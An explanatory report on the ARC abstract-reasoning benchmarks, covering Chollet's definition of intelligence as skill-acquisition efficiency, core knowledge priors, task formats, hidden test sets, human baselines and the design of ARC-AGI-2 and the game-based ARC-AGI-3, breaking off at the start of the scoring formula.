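# ARC-style tests of abstract reasoning in AI, and whether their design works in other modalities

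## What is an ARC-style test?

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a collection of grid puzzles that tests whether a person or an AI system can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, introduced it in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns something new, since a high score on a familiar kind of problem may reflect little more than practice. ARC Prize, a nonprofit foundation that Chollet and Mike Knoop set up in 2024, now maintains the original test and its two successors.

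An ARC-style test, in the broad sense, is any test made up of puzzles, or tasks, that each have their own unstated rule. The solver studies a few solved examples, infers the rule and applies it to a new input. The material can be coloured grids, photographs or sounds.

### A small task, worked in full

One example task uses a grid two cells high and eight cells wide, with three coloured two-by-two squares on a black background. In the first solved example, the squares are red, blue and blue, from left to right. The output is a grid of the same size, with the red square in the same place and all other cells black. An input with its correct output is called a demonstration pair.

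One rule that fits this pair is "keep only the object whose colour occurs once". "Keep the leftmost object" also fits, because the red square is both the leftmost object and the only red one. A second demonstration pair rules out the leftmost rule. Its squares are yellow, green and yellow from left to right, and only the green one remains in the output.

| Grid | Squares, left to right | "Colour that occurs once" keeps | "Leftmost" keeps | Correct output keeps |
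|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | red, blue, blue | red | red | red |
| Pair 2 | yellow, green, yellow | green | yellow | green |
| Test input | orange, orange, grey | grey | orange | grey |

The solver sees both pairs in full but only the input of the last row. The correct answer is a black grid, two cells by eight, with a grey square at its right end.

People who write such tasks have to check for unintended rules that also fit the demonstrations. In one task from *EasyARC*, a simplified relative of ARC, the output takes the colour of the lower side of the grid (Unsal and Akkus, 2025). A solver could easily think the rule was to use the most common colour or the rarest, so Unsal and Akkus varied the demonstrations until neither of those rules fit. Some unintended rules are harmless because they give the same answer as the intended one. For example, "Keep the object that has no exact copy"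 also fits both pairs above, and it leads to the same grey square.

Strictly speaking, no number of examples can narrow the possible rules to one. The rule "Keep the red or the green square, and if there is neither, keep the leftmost" fits both pairs but gives the wrong answer on the test input. Hardly anyone would think of it, because people already have some idea of which rules are natural. Chollet tried to list the concepts a solver needs to judge this, and limited ARC to them: objects that hold together and persist, small numbers and counting, simple geometry, and agents that pursue goals. He calls them core knowledge priors, and meant them to be close to what humans know from birth or very early childhood. He said it was unclear whether ARC captures them correctly.

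### Format and scoring

Real tasks are usually bigger than this one. According to Chollet, grids in the original corpus range from a single cell to 30 by 30, with a median height of 9 and a median width of 10. There are ten colours, counting black. A task has 3.3 demonstration pairs on average and usually one test input, rarely two or three. In one task he prints, which is nearly the reverse of the worked example, the solver has to count the objects and pick the one that appears most often.

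The solver constructs the output grid by choosing its height, its width and the colour of every cell. The answer must match the correct output exactly, and a task with several test inputs counts as solved only if the answers to all of them are right. Chollet allowed three trials per test input, partly to allow for accidental errors and partly because a task might be slightly ambiguous. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on the benchmark, reports that the current limit is two. The score is the share of tasks solved.

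Unlike exact matching, partial credit would reward solvers who haven't found the rule. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* mentions that some teams also track the percentage of correct cells as a rough indicator of progress. In the worked task, a solver who wrongly keeps the leftmost square still gets half of the sixteen cells right. A solver who submits an all-black grid gets twelve right, or 75%, without looking at the examples.

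### Public and hidden tasks

The original corpus has 1,000 tasks. Chollet published 400 as a training set, which lets developers and their systems learn the format, and another 400 as a public evaluation set. He held back the remaining 200.

Evaluation tasks must be hidden because a developer who can read a task can solve it and write the solution into the program, which then gets credit for the developer's reasoning. Tasks published online can also end up in a model's training data by accident. Chollet required that the evaluation tasks be new to both the system and its developer, and only a hidden set can enforce that.

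ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reports a 2024 re-test of icecuber, the program that won the 2020 ARC competition. It solved 39% of the public evaluation tasks and 17% of a hidden set. Part of the drop occurs because the original corpus's public tasks are somewhat easier than its hidden ones. Difficulty probably doesn't explain all of it, though, because an entry by Ryan Greenblatt scored 42% on the public tasks and 43% on the same hidden set.

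ARC Prize now keeps two kinds of hidden set because the best-known commercial models run on their owners' computers, and anyone testing them has to send the tasks to those owners. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1* page lists 100 "semi-private" tasks for this purpose, introduced in mid-2024, and 100 private ones for its competition. ARC Prize requires model providers to agree not to retain the semi-private tasks, but acknowledges that some may still leak over time. Very few people have access to the private set.

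### Fluid and crystallised ability

Chollet designed ARC to measure what psychologists had long called fluid ability. In 1943 Raymond Cattell divided adult mental capacity into two kinds, fluid and crystallised. He described fluid ability as the capacity to "discriminate and perceive relations between any fundaments, new or old". Crystallised ability consists of habits "long established in a particular field", which a person once needed fluid ability to acquire but can now use without fresh insight. Brown (2016), in *Hebb and Cattell*, traces the idea through letters of the period and concludes that Cattell took much of it from the psychologist Donald Hebb and renamed it.

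The definitions have changed little since. *Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition* (Scherrer, Breit and Preckel, 2024) describes fluid intelligence as deliberately solving novel problems that existing knowledge cannot resolve. Psychologists usually measure crystallised intelligence with questions of fact, such as what the capital of Peru is. Someone who has never seen a puzzle like the one above and works out why the green square stays is mostly using fluid intelligence, also called fluid reasoning.

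ARC is meant to test only fluid intelligence, so it contains no words and no pictures of real things. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* page gives written English as an example of what to leave out, because it would disadvantage people who do not know the language and AI systems without extensive training on text.

The separation is never complete. Cattell himself held that intelligence tests measure "the combined resultants" of both abilities at every age. The mix also depends on who is taking the test. A person who has done five hundred odd-one-out puzzles will recognise the worked task at a glance and need very little fluid reasoning to solve it. The same could be true of an AI system trained on many ARC-like grids, and much of the argument over ARC scores is about this possibility.

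### The precedent of Raven's matrices

The closest precedent for ARC among tests for humans is Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test from the 1930s that psychologists still use widely to measure fluid ability. In the advanced version, each item is a three-by-three grid of figures with the bottom right one missing. The figures change along the rows and columns according to one or more rules, and the test-taker picks the missing figure from eight options.

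Test-takers can infer the rules from the matrix, construct the missing figure mentally and look for it among those eight options, or they can eliminate the options that don't fit. In *Individual Differences in Strategy and the Item-Position Effect in Reasoning Ability Measures*, von Gugelberg and Troche (2025) tracked the eye movements of 210 people who took the advanced test. The tendency to construct the answer was associated with higher reasoning ability, as in earlier research. So a multiple-choice score partly reflects how well people eliminate options, and a blind guess has a one in eight chance of being right.

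The clearest difference between ARC and the classic Raven's format is that ARC gives no answer options, so solvers cannot work by elimination. Even a solver who has worked out that the answer is a grid of two cells by eight could fill it in ten million billion ways, using ten colours. *A Log File Analysis on the Validity of Partial Solutions* (Weber, Krieger and colleagues, 2023) describes newer matrix tests for people that also drop the options. In the one it used, test-takers assemble the missing figure from a kit of 24 symbols. The designers of that test also wanted to prevent elimination and make lucky guesses rare.

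ARC's rules also vary more than those of matrix tests. Matrix tests tend to combine a small set of rules, such as adding figures together or rotating them, which a developer can program in advance. Chollet made most ARC tasks by hand and tried to give each its own rule, so that nobody could solve the whole set by discovering a single procedure that generated it. He acknowledged that some tasks might still overlap conceptually.

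### How AI systems take the test

Most of the AI systems in the following chapters are language models. A language model learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it answers in text. A reasoning model is a language model further trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. A vision-language model takes images as well as text, and answers in text. A modality is the form in which information comes in or goes out, such as text, still images, video or sound.

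People see an ARC task as a picture. Models usually get it as text, and the text is in fact the original: ARC stores every grid as rows of whole numbers from 0 to 9, and the colours are a convenience for human eyes. Under the usual palette black is 0, green is 3 and yellow is 4, so the second demonstration pair above looks like this:

```
input                output
4 4 0 3 3 0 4 4      0 0 0 3 3 0 0 0
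4 4 0 3 3 0 4 4      0 0 0 3 3 0 0 0
```

A typical prompt explains that each number stands for a colour and asks the model to infer the transformation. The wording can be very short, but researchers choose the layout of the numbers carefully. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) compares nine ways to write a grid as text and chooses plain comma-separated values.

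Some researchers do use pictures. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) describes a set-up in which a vision-language model receives each grid as a coloured image, with 32 by 32 pixels per cell, without the underlying numbers. The model still writes its answer in digits. ARC Prize does not require models to be able to process images.

The format changes the problem. A person immediately sees the green square as one object. In the text version, its upper and lower halves are on different lines, so a model that reads the numbers in order reaches the lower half eight numbers after the upper half, or thirty numbers after it in a grid of the maximum width. But the model doesn't have to work out where one cell ends and the next begins, or whether two greens are the same.

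Two questions about ARC remain. The first is whether a system that solves these tasks has worked out new rules, or has practised so much on similar grids that few of the rules are new to it. The second is whether the design works in other modalities. The rule "keep only the one that occurs once" could also apply to fruit in a photograph or instruments in a recording. But a solver would first have to recognise the fruit or tell the instruments apart, so a wrong answer might come from a mistake in perception or in working out the rule.

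## Why build a test whose content cannot be memorised?

People reasonably assume that a strong human chess player is clever in other ways too. Nobody is born knowing chess or has centuries to practise, so the player must have learned the game with abilities that would also help elsewhere. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet argues that this inference fails for machines, because a chess program may owe its skill to methods that are useless for anything else. Some researchers in the 1970s hoped that building a champion chess program would teach them how people think. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but by Chollet's account the field had learned very little about human thought in the process.

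### Two ways to buy skill

Chollet claims that a developer can "buy" skill at any known task without improving a system's ability to generalise. The developer can write knowledge of the task into the program, which adds to the system's priors (everything relevant that it has before it starts on the task), or supply more training data, which Chollet calls experience. ARC Prize still gives this argument as its reason for not treating skill at particular tasks as a sign of intelligence.

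He illustrates the second way with a hashtable, which stores answers and looks them up. His version also handles new situations, by returning the answer for the most similar stored one. To make it play a video game, a developer could record a huge number of screens and store a good move with each. For each new screen, the program would make the move stored with the nearest recorded screen. If the recorded screens are close enough together, there is always a good match and the program plays well.

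According to Chollet, this hashtable would "solve" any task for which developers can generate unlimited data. But how far it generalises depends only on how it measures similarity, so a billion extra screens would improve its play without helping it generalise any further.

The example shows only that a system can score highly with almost no generalisation. It doesn't show that any real system works this way, and for many tasks nobody could collect enough data. A ten-by-ten grid with ten colours has 10^100 possible states, more than any table could cover.

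Chollet's real-world example is OpenAI Five, a system that OpenAI trained to play the video game Dota 2 and that beat champion players. It had practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years, but could play with only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people well below champion level found reliable ways to beat it. Chollet doesn't object to this kind of training if the goal is to play Dota 2 well, but he does object to treating the result as progress towards general intelligence.

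He therefore argues that skill at any fixed task cannot demonstrate intelligence. A test of intelligence would have to measure how well a system learns many tasks it has not prepared for.

### New to the system and new to its makers

Chollet distinguishes four levels of generalisation. A program that plays noughts and crosses by listing every possible position does not generalise at all, because it never meets anything unexpected. An image classifier that tells cats from dogs has local generalisation, because it can handle new photographs of the same kind as those in its training data. Broad generalisation means coping with a whole category of tasks, including situations that the developers could not foresee. Chollet's example is a household robot that can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Extreme generalisation means coping with new kinds of task that share only abstract features with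 anything the system has met, and Chollet knew of no examples outside biology.

A system can seem to be at a higher level than it is if its developers have done the generalising. A developer might read a hundred grid puzzles, notice that many involve picking the odd one out, and write a routine for that. Her program could then solve an odd-one-out puzzle it has never seen, and so pass a test of what Chollet calls system-centric generalisation. But the developer recognised the type of problem and found the method, and the program only applied it.

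Chollet therefore asks for developer-aware generalisation, the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has met before. This is much harder to check, because an examiner can search a training set for copies of a test item but can't search a developer's memory. Keeping the evaluation tasks secret stops developers from preparing for those exact tasks, and giving each task its own rule is meant to stop them from preparing for types of task.

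### Intelligence as efficiency

The second part of the paper turns this argument into a definition. Chollet defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills across a chosen set of tasks, called the scope, after accounting for its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising from training to test. In the formal version, the intelligent system produces a program that performs the task, revises it during training, and submits a final version for evaluation. This separates the skill of the final program from the intelligence of the process that produced it.

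With slightly simplified notation, the formula is:

```
I = average over all tasks T in the scope of

    w(T) · θ(T) · Σ [ Pr(C) · GD / (P + E) ]
                  C
```

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Scope | The set of tasks over which one wants to measure intelligence |
| w(T) | How much value the person measuring places on skill at task T |
| θ(T) | The level of skill the system has to reach on T |
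| C and Pr(C) | A course of training that gets the system to that level, and the probability of that course |
| GD | Generalisation difficulty: how much of the solution neither the training nor the system's starting state supplies |
| P | Priors: how much of the solution the system's starting state supplies |
| E | Experience: how much relevant information the system receives in training that it did not already have |

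Chollet measures GD, P and E using algorithmic complexity, a concept from algorithmic information theory. An object's algorithmic complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A million zeros have low complexity because a very short program can print them, whereas the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list. Chollet expresses each quantity as a fraction of the length of the shortest program that performs the task well enough.

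Suppose the only task is a game with a weight of 1, and the shortest adequate program for it is 1,000 bits long. Three systems all reach a skill of 0.9. Each starts with 100 of the 1,000 bits, so its priors are 0.1.

| System | Skill | GD | P | E | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 × 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.1 |
| Slow learner | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 × 0.7 / 0.9 = 0.7 |
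| Exhaustively trained | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 × 0 / 1.0 = 0 |

The quick learner gets one lesson containing 200 new bits. The slow learner needs the same lesson four times, and the 200 bits count as experience each time because it hasn't yet absorbed them. Both then work out the other 700 bits for themselves, which makes the generalisation difficulty 0.7. An ordinary skill test would rank the two equal, but by Chollet's measure the quick learner is three times as intelligent.

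The third system's training covers every kind of situation in the game and supplies all 900 missing bits. This leaves nothing to generalise, so the result is zero however well the system plays, as it is for the hashtable.

Nobody can calculate these numbers for a real system. Mathematicians have proved that no general procedure can find the length of the shortest program for an arbitrary object. The calculation would also require a list of all the tasks in the scope, the probability of every possible course of training, and a full description of what each system knows at the start. Nobody can give such a description of a human brain. The formula's weights are a matter of opinion. Chollet offers the formula as a guide to what a test should control. It leaves out computing time, energy and risk, which he acknowledges matter for other purposes.

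ARC replaces the calculation with a design meant to hold most of the terms steady. All solvers get the same few demonstration pairs, so their experience of a task is small and roughly equal. The tasks require only a short list of basic concepts, so extra knowledge should be of little use. Each task has a new rule, which keeps the generalisation difficulty above zero. If this works, the remaining differences in skill should reflect differences in efficiency.

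The weak point is the priors, which in the formula include everything a system learned before it saw the task. For a language model, that means whatever it took from its training text, along with any grid puzzles its developers had it practise on. An ARC score does not measure how large those priors are. The test's protection against memorisation depends on its tasks being different enough from anything in the training material, and a later chapter examines whether that protection held.

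### Where the core knowledge priors come from

Chollet took his list of basic concepts from the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke. In *Core knowledge*, Spelke and Kinzler (2007) argue that people start with a small number of separate systems and build later skills on them. They reject both the view that the mind is a single all-purpose learning device and the view that it is a collection of hundreds of specialised ones.

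Kinzler and Spelke (2007), in *Core systems in human cognition*, describe four core systems. The first represents objects, which hold together, move along continuous paths and affect each other only by contact. The second represents agents, which pursue goals by efficient means. The third handles approximate number, and the fourth handles the distances, angles and directions of surrounding surfaces. They group the first two as dealing with things people can perceive and the other two as dealing with more abstract entities.

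Much of the evidence comes from how long infants look at things. Spelke (2024), in *Précis of What Babies Know*, describes an experiment she ran with Philip Kellman. Four-month-olds watched a rod whose middle was hidden behind a block until they lost interest. The researchers then removed the block and showed them either a complete rod or two short pieces with a gap. Infants who had seen a stationary rod looked equally long at both, but those who had seen the two visible ends move back and forth together reacted to the broken rod as more surprising. This suggests they had taken the ends to be parts of one object. Newly hatched chicks with no visual experience also see partly hidden objects as complete.

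ARC applies these concepts to grids of coloured cells. A solver should see touching cells of one colour as an object, and recognise it as the same object when something else partly covers it. In some tasks, an object moves until it touches another. The grids don't show time passing, but an input and its output can represent the start and end of a purposeful action, such as a line going around obstacles to reach a target. Solvers also need to count to about ten and recognise symmetry, rotation and containment.

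The match with Spelke's theory is loose, most clearly for numbers. Spelke and Kinzler describe the core number system as approximate. At six months, infants can tell two quantities apart if one is twice the other, and adults need a ratio of between 1.15 and 1.3, depending on the task. Eight squares against seven is a ratio of 1.14, so even an adult would have to count them. On Spelke's account, people learn exact number, largely through language. She cites studies of deaf adults who had never learned a conventional sign language and had a limited grasp of exact numbers. Some ARC tasks would also be unfair to the Munduruku, an Amazonian people who have no words for exact numbers above three, even though they compare large quantities as accurately as educated French adults.

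This hardly matters for most test-takers, because they learned to count long ago. But it means that ARC's priors are things nearly everyone picks up early, and some are not strictly innate. ARC Prize now describes them as "either present at birth or acquired very early in human development", which is easier to defend.

### The dispute over innate knowledge

Psychologists disagree about how much infants know from the start. Spelke has revised her own list of innate systems. In 2007 she and Kinzler proposed four, plus a tentative fifth for social partners. By 2024 she had six, with separate systems for places and geometry and another for social beings. Many of the 25 commentaries published with her article argued for more innate structure than she proposes, including systems for substances such as sand and for moral judgement, while three argued that her account was too strong.

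In one of those three, Karen Adolph and Mark Schmuckler object to inferring what babies know from how long they look at something. Looking time reduces a varied behaviour to one number, and it works only for groups. They cite a later eye-tracking study of the rod experiment. Infants who had looked at the moving ends of the rod then treated the broken rod as new, but infants who had looked mostly at the block or the background did not. So what infants perceive seems to depend partly on where they look, and they may have to learn where to look.

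Spelke replies that experiments on infants' reaching confirm the findings about objects, and that work on chicks and other animals supports many of her conclusions. She also redefines an innate system as one that works the first time the infant gets usable information about the things it represents. The animal studies seem the stronger part of her reply, since researchers can control everything a chick has seen. They support the object system much better than they support counting or symmetry.

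AI researchers have also studied whether a machine needs such knowledge built in. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested V-JEPA, a model that learns from ordinary videos by predicting an abstract summary of hidden parts, without reconstructing every pixel. Nobody programmed it with a concept of objects. The researchers showed it pairs of clips, one of which was physically impossible, such as a ball rolling behind a screen and never coming out. They measured how far the model's predictions were from what happened next, and took the larger error in each pair as a sign of surprise.

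V-JEPA picked out the impossible clip in 98% of pairs on one benchmark, and in 66% and 62% on two others, where guessing would give 50%. Versions trained on about a week's worth of video still beat chance. The model did well on objects that vanish and poorly on collisions. Garrido and colleagues conclude that a system can acquire some core knowledge by general learning. This means an AI system can have priors similar to those of infants without anyone having written them in, though it doesn't show how infants acquire theirs.

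*Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* (2022), a reader's commentary, raises a more basic doubt about whether human minds work with "priors" at all. It treats the word as a mathematically convenient but awkward summary of what a person believes. Chollet's formula does require separating what a solver brought to the task from what it learned there, but the ARC tasks will be fair as long as everyone who takes them has the same basic concepts, whether innate, learned in infancy or learned from video.

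### Is efficiency the right thing to measure?

Many people judge artificial general intelligence (AGI) by a different standard, such as whether a system can do most economically valuable work. ARC Prize considers that a useful goal but a wrong measure of intelligence. A system could do all the world's office work and still count as rather unintelligent by Chollet's definition if it needed a million examples of every job to learn it. His measure has little advantage for predicting how AI will affect employment, but it is more useful for predicting how a system will perform where there are few examples.

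*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts skill-acquisition efficiency as a workable definition of intelligence and as one manifestation of it, but expresses doubt that everything people mean by the word reduces to this efficiency.

*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) raises the technical difficulty that the definition treats learners as if they learned at a constant rate. Suppose Anna reaches a skill of 50% after ten games and 90% after a thousand, while Ben needs a hundred games for 50% but only two hundred for 90%. Anna learns more efficiently up to 50%, and Ben up to 90%. Chollet's formula can handle this because it specifies a level of skill for each task, but the ranking then depends on which level the examiner picks. The paper also raises the question of which kind of learning to test, since a learner may be efficient when a teacher supplies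 correct answers and inefficient when it has to explore. The original ARC tests only the first kind.

The formula in Chollet's definition averages over a whole scope of tasks, but ARC samples only a small part of that scope. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions of AGI, credits Chollet's approach with being hard to satisfy by adding training data, but warns that a test built on one class of abstract puzzle may measure aptitude for that class. This seems the most serious of the objections, since it could be true even if Chollet's definition were perfect.

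### Why the scope is human

*On the universal definition of intelligence* also criticises Chollet for accepting a human-centred definition in exchange for precision. Chollet does this deliberately. He argues that general intelligence is a meaningless term until someone specifies which tasks it covers, and he supports this with David Wolpert and William Macready's No Free Lunch theorem. Under this theorem, all search methods perform equally well on average across all possible problems.

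Suppose a row of black and white cells begins black, white, black, white. Most people would expect black next, but exactly half of all possible rows that start this way continue with black. Across all these rows, continuing the pattern is right half the time, and so is breaking it or always guessing white. Continuing the pattern is a good strategy only in a world where patterns tend to continue.

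A method that does better than chance must therefore suit some problems more than others, and Chollet concludes that human intelligence is specialised too. He notes, for example, that people are good at spotting a short path through a set of points but very bad at finding the longest one, although the two problems are much alike for a computer.

The theorem doesn't fully justify Chollet's focus on human tasks. It gives equal weight to every conceivable problem, including endless rows of random cells, but as Chollet acknowledges, the problems that arise in our universe are a much narrower set. One could try to define intelligence over that set. He chooses human tasks for practical reasons. Humans are the only example of broad intelligence we can compare with, and we would have trouble designing or even recognising a test for a mind with very different priors. This is a good reason to test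 human-like intelligence first, but it also means that a system could be highly capable in ways that ARC would never reveal.

### Chollet's requirements, and where ARC falls short of them

Chollet turns his argument into requirements for a good benchmark. It should show that its scores predict success at something beyond the test, and different researchers who test the same system should get the same result. It should test developer-aware generalisation and state how much of it the tasks require. Nobody should be able to improve a score by generating unlimited practice material. The benchmark should list all the priors it assumes, and assume only priors that humans have, so that people and machines can take the same test after a similar amount of practice.

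By his own account, the first version of ARC met only some of these. He had not established that ARC scores predict performance on anything else, so a person who does well might just be good at ARC. ARC Prize now calls its series "the only AI benchmark that measures our progress towards general intelligence", a claim that would need evidence that scores predict performance on other tasks.

He aimed for broad generalisation, the level of the coffee-making robot, but he also had not measured generalisation difficulty, so he had no figure for how far the evaluation tasks were from the training tasks. He planned to estimate each task's difficulty from how well large numbers of people did on it.

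He also worried that, because the corpus was small, a program might find shortcuts that require no intelligence. He proposed holding public competitions to look for such shortcuts, and adding new tasks if any turned up.

Chollet's last criticism is that the format gives a solver either full credit or none, and little chance to try out ideas and learn from the results. He suggested letting the solver request new inputs for the same rule, propose an answer to each and find out whether it was right, until it could answer reliably. The score would depend on how much feedback the solver needed. Such a test would measure efficiency directly, whereas the original ARC fixes the number of examples and records only whether the solver succeeded.

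## How are the three ARC benchmarks built and scored?

ARC Prize has released two successors to the original corpus, which it now calls ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the grid puzzles but makes their rules harder. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games that come without instructions. Solvers can test ideas and see the results, which Chollet had wanted since 2019.

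### Flaws in ARC-AGI-1

*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) lists several weaknesses of the original benchmark, including that a computer can solve many of its tasks by brute force. The best entry in the 2020 competition solved 20% of the private tasks, but the entries between them solved 49%, and most of the successful ones relied on brute-force program search. Such an entry tries ready-made operations, such as "rotate the grid" or "keep the largest object", singly and then in combination, until it finds a sequence that turns every demonstration input into its output.

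With 100 operations, there are 100 programs of one step, 10,000 of two steps and 10 billion of five. The method therefore works only if the rules are short. Vahdati and colleagues report that most ARC-AGI-1 tasks need one or two reasoning steps.

The other weaknesses concern measurement. ARC Prize's human data for the private tasks came from only two people, who scored 97% and 98%. Those scores were also too high to distinguish good reasoners from excellent ones. Because the public tasks were easier than the hidden ones, a drop in score between the two, such as icecuber's, was hard to interpret.

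Finally, all four competitions from 2020 to 2024 used the same 100 private tasks, and entrants received an estimated 10,000 scores on them. A single score reveals very little, but a team that changes one routine and sees its score rise has learned something about the hidden tasks, and this information adds up over thousands of submissions.

### Harder rules in the same format

ARC-AGI-2 uses the same grid format, ten colours and two attempts per test input as ARC-AGI-1. Epoch AI's *ARC-AGI-2* page lists 1,000 training tasks and 360 evaluation tasks, the latter split equally among public, semi-private and private sets. The new tasks tend to have larger grids, more objects and more concepts, but most of the extra difficulty comes from how their rules combine.

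Some tasks require symbolic interpretation, which means that an object in the grid stands for something else. In one public task, coloured rectangles with holes serve as a key. If the blue rectangle has one hole and the red one has two, the solver must colour every two-hole shape red. The symbols have these meanings only in that task, so nobody can learn them beforehand.

Other tasks have multi-step rules. In one, the solver places objects one after another, and each object's position and orientation depend on where the previous one went, so the solver has to place the first four to find where the fifth belongs.

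Some tasks also have context-dependent rules. In one, the solver must pick out some shapes and stack them at the side of the grid, but the colour of the shapes' outlines determines which side. A solver who notices only the stacking will put some shapes in the wrong place. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* notes that the AI systems of the time could reliably find and apply a single overall rule, but struggled when several rules interacted.

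ARC Prize also addressed the measurement problems by having reviewers compare the candidate tasks side by side and look for pairs that a single program could probably solve. They sorted the tasks into the three evaluation sets so that average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point between sets. This makes a gap between public and hidden scores much more informative. When ARC Prize verifies an outside team's result, it accepts a difference of ten points between public and semi-private scores on ARC-AGI-1, but only three on ARC-AGI-2. Sets matched on human accuracy may still differ in how hard they are for a machine.

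During the 2025 competition, ARC Prize showed entrants only their scores on the semi-private tasks, to limit leaks. After the competition closed, it calculated their scores on the private set and based the final ranking on those.

### How well people do on ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize tested the candidate tasks on 407 people between November 2024 and May 2025, mostly in San Diego. They worked alone at computers for 90 minutes and received $115 to $150, plus $5 for each task they solved. Their occupation, technical experience and self-reported skill at puzzles were not clearly related to how well they did, which supports the claim that the tasks need no special knowledge.

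A task qualified if at least two people solved at least one of its test inputs within two attempts. ARC Prize therefore describes ARC-AGI-2 as 100% solvable by humans. The 100% applies to the panel as a whole, and individuals did much worse. Across all candidate tasks, including many that ARC Prize later dropped, 62% of attempts at a test input succeeded. For tasks in the final benchmark, Chollet and colleagues report that people solved 66% of the test inputs they attempted, or 75% when averaged by task.

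These averages may be too high for the semi-private tasks that count toward scores. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the easier training tasks raise the 75% average. Judging by a chart in the ARC-AGI-2 paper, about 4.8 people solved the typical semi-private task. ARC Prize had announced that nine or ten people tried each task on average, so the post puts average human performance on that set at 53% or lower. This estimate is rough because the paper says two to ten people tried each task, and the success rate would be higher if fewer people tried them. An average between one half and two thirds seems reasonable.

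The post also points out that the two-solver rule lets in some very hard tasks by luck. If only one person in nine can solve a task and nine people try it, there is a 26% chance that two or more succeed and the task qualifies. Some tasks may also have more than one defensible answer. ARC Prize acknowledges that a few are deliberately ambiguous and gives this as a reason for allowing two attempts.

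On the other hand, the payment scheme probably lowered human scores. Anyone trying to earn the most in 90 minutes would have skipped hard tasks and looked for easy ones. The averages therefore reflect short attempts (the median took 2.3 minutes), and people might do better with more patience. ARC Prize set the threshold for its $700,000 grand prize at 85% of the private tasks, well above the average tester's score.

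### Games without instructions

In ARC-AGI-2, the solver still gets all the relevant information at the start and is told what to produce. ARC Prize wanted its next benchmark to test whether a system can find information for itself, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. It was also worried about a newer way to prepare models for the test, in which a developer generates millions of tasks similar to the public ones and trains a model on them. If the hidden tasks closely resemble the public ones, the model will then have trained on something close to each hidden task.

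ARC-AGI-3 therefore consists of games, which ARC Prize calls environments. The player can be a person or an AI agent, meaning a system that chooses actions and sees their results. According to ARC Prize's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. A game uses some or all of seven actions: five keys, an undo button and selecting a cell by its coordinates. Nothing changes between actions except short animations, so quick reactions don't help.

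The instructions to AI agents begin, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." They leave out what winning involves and what the keys do. Human testers get the same information. The games have four-character codes for names because a descriptive name might give away the goal.

One public ARC-AGI-3 game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. A new player has to find out which cell or group of cells they control, what counts as a wall, what the guards do and where to go. The game has nine levels. ARC-AGI-3 games generally start with an easy introductory level, and later levels combine what the player has learned. Every game must involve several mechanics, because ARC Prize did not want games that only repeat one idea on a larger scale.

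The designers again limited themselves to core knowledge priors. They added everyday physics, such as gravity and bouncing, to their list and dropped counting. The games contain no letters, digits or pictures of recognisable objects such as keys or flowers, and do not rely on conventions such as green for "go".

ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 private ones. Most of its tasks are therefore hidden, whereas ARC-AGI-2 has far more public tasks than hidden ones. The public games demonstrate the format, and the hidden games deliberately use other mechanics, so training on imitations of the public games should help less.

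ARC Prize has published conflicting statements about how hard the public games are compared with the hidden ones. In its technical paper, it describes the public games as much easier for both people and AI. In its current testing policy, it describes them as harder than the semi-private games and tells readers to expect higher semi-private scores. Until ARC Prize explains this conflict, a gap between public and semi-private scores is hard to interpret.

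### Checks on each game

ARC Prize checks that two games are different enough by asking whether one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. For example, if each game needs a 300-line program and a single program of 300 lines or fewer solves both, the games share too much and probably fail the check. If the shortest joint program has 500 lines, they pass.

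This is a practical version of the algorithmic complexity in Chollet's formula, and is more precise than the reviewers' judgement in ARC-AGI-2. It is still approximate, because nobody can be sure that they have found the shortest program.

Another check guards against winning by luck. Software starts from a level's opening state, tries every available action and records which state each one leads to, merging routes that reach the same state. From the resulting map, it can estimate how often random play would win, or at least put limits on how often. ARC Prize's threshold is that random play should solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries.

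Opening levels are evidently allowed to be easier to win by random play. The technical paper's example is the first level of the game ls20, which random play wins once in 355 tries. The designers accept this because that level is meant to show players how the game works.

Ten members of the public then test each game, and ARC Prize accepts it only if at least two of them finish every level. If fewer do, the developers watch recordings to see where people got stuck and revise the game. Testers have about 20 minutes per game and may play each one only once. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* explains that only a first run measures learning, since a second would partly measure memory. The paper reports 486 participants and 414 candidate games, of which 135 are now in the benchmark.

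### Counting actions

The ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how many actions the agent took as well as on the levels it finished, because pressing every key in every situation will eventually finish some levels. ARC Prize calls the score Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE (pronounced "ray"). Only moves that affect the game count, so the time an agent spends computing between moves doesn't change its score. In terms of Chollet's definition, RHAE measures how much experience of the game the agent needed.

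ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the current rules, which in symbols are:

```
Level score:   S = min( 1.15, (h / a)² )

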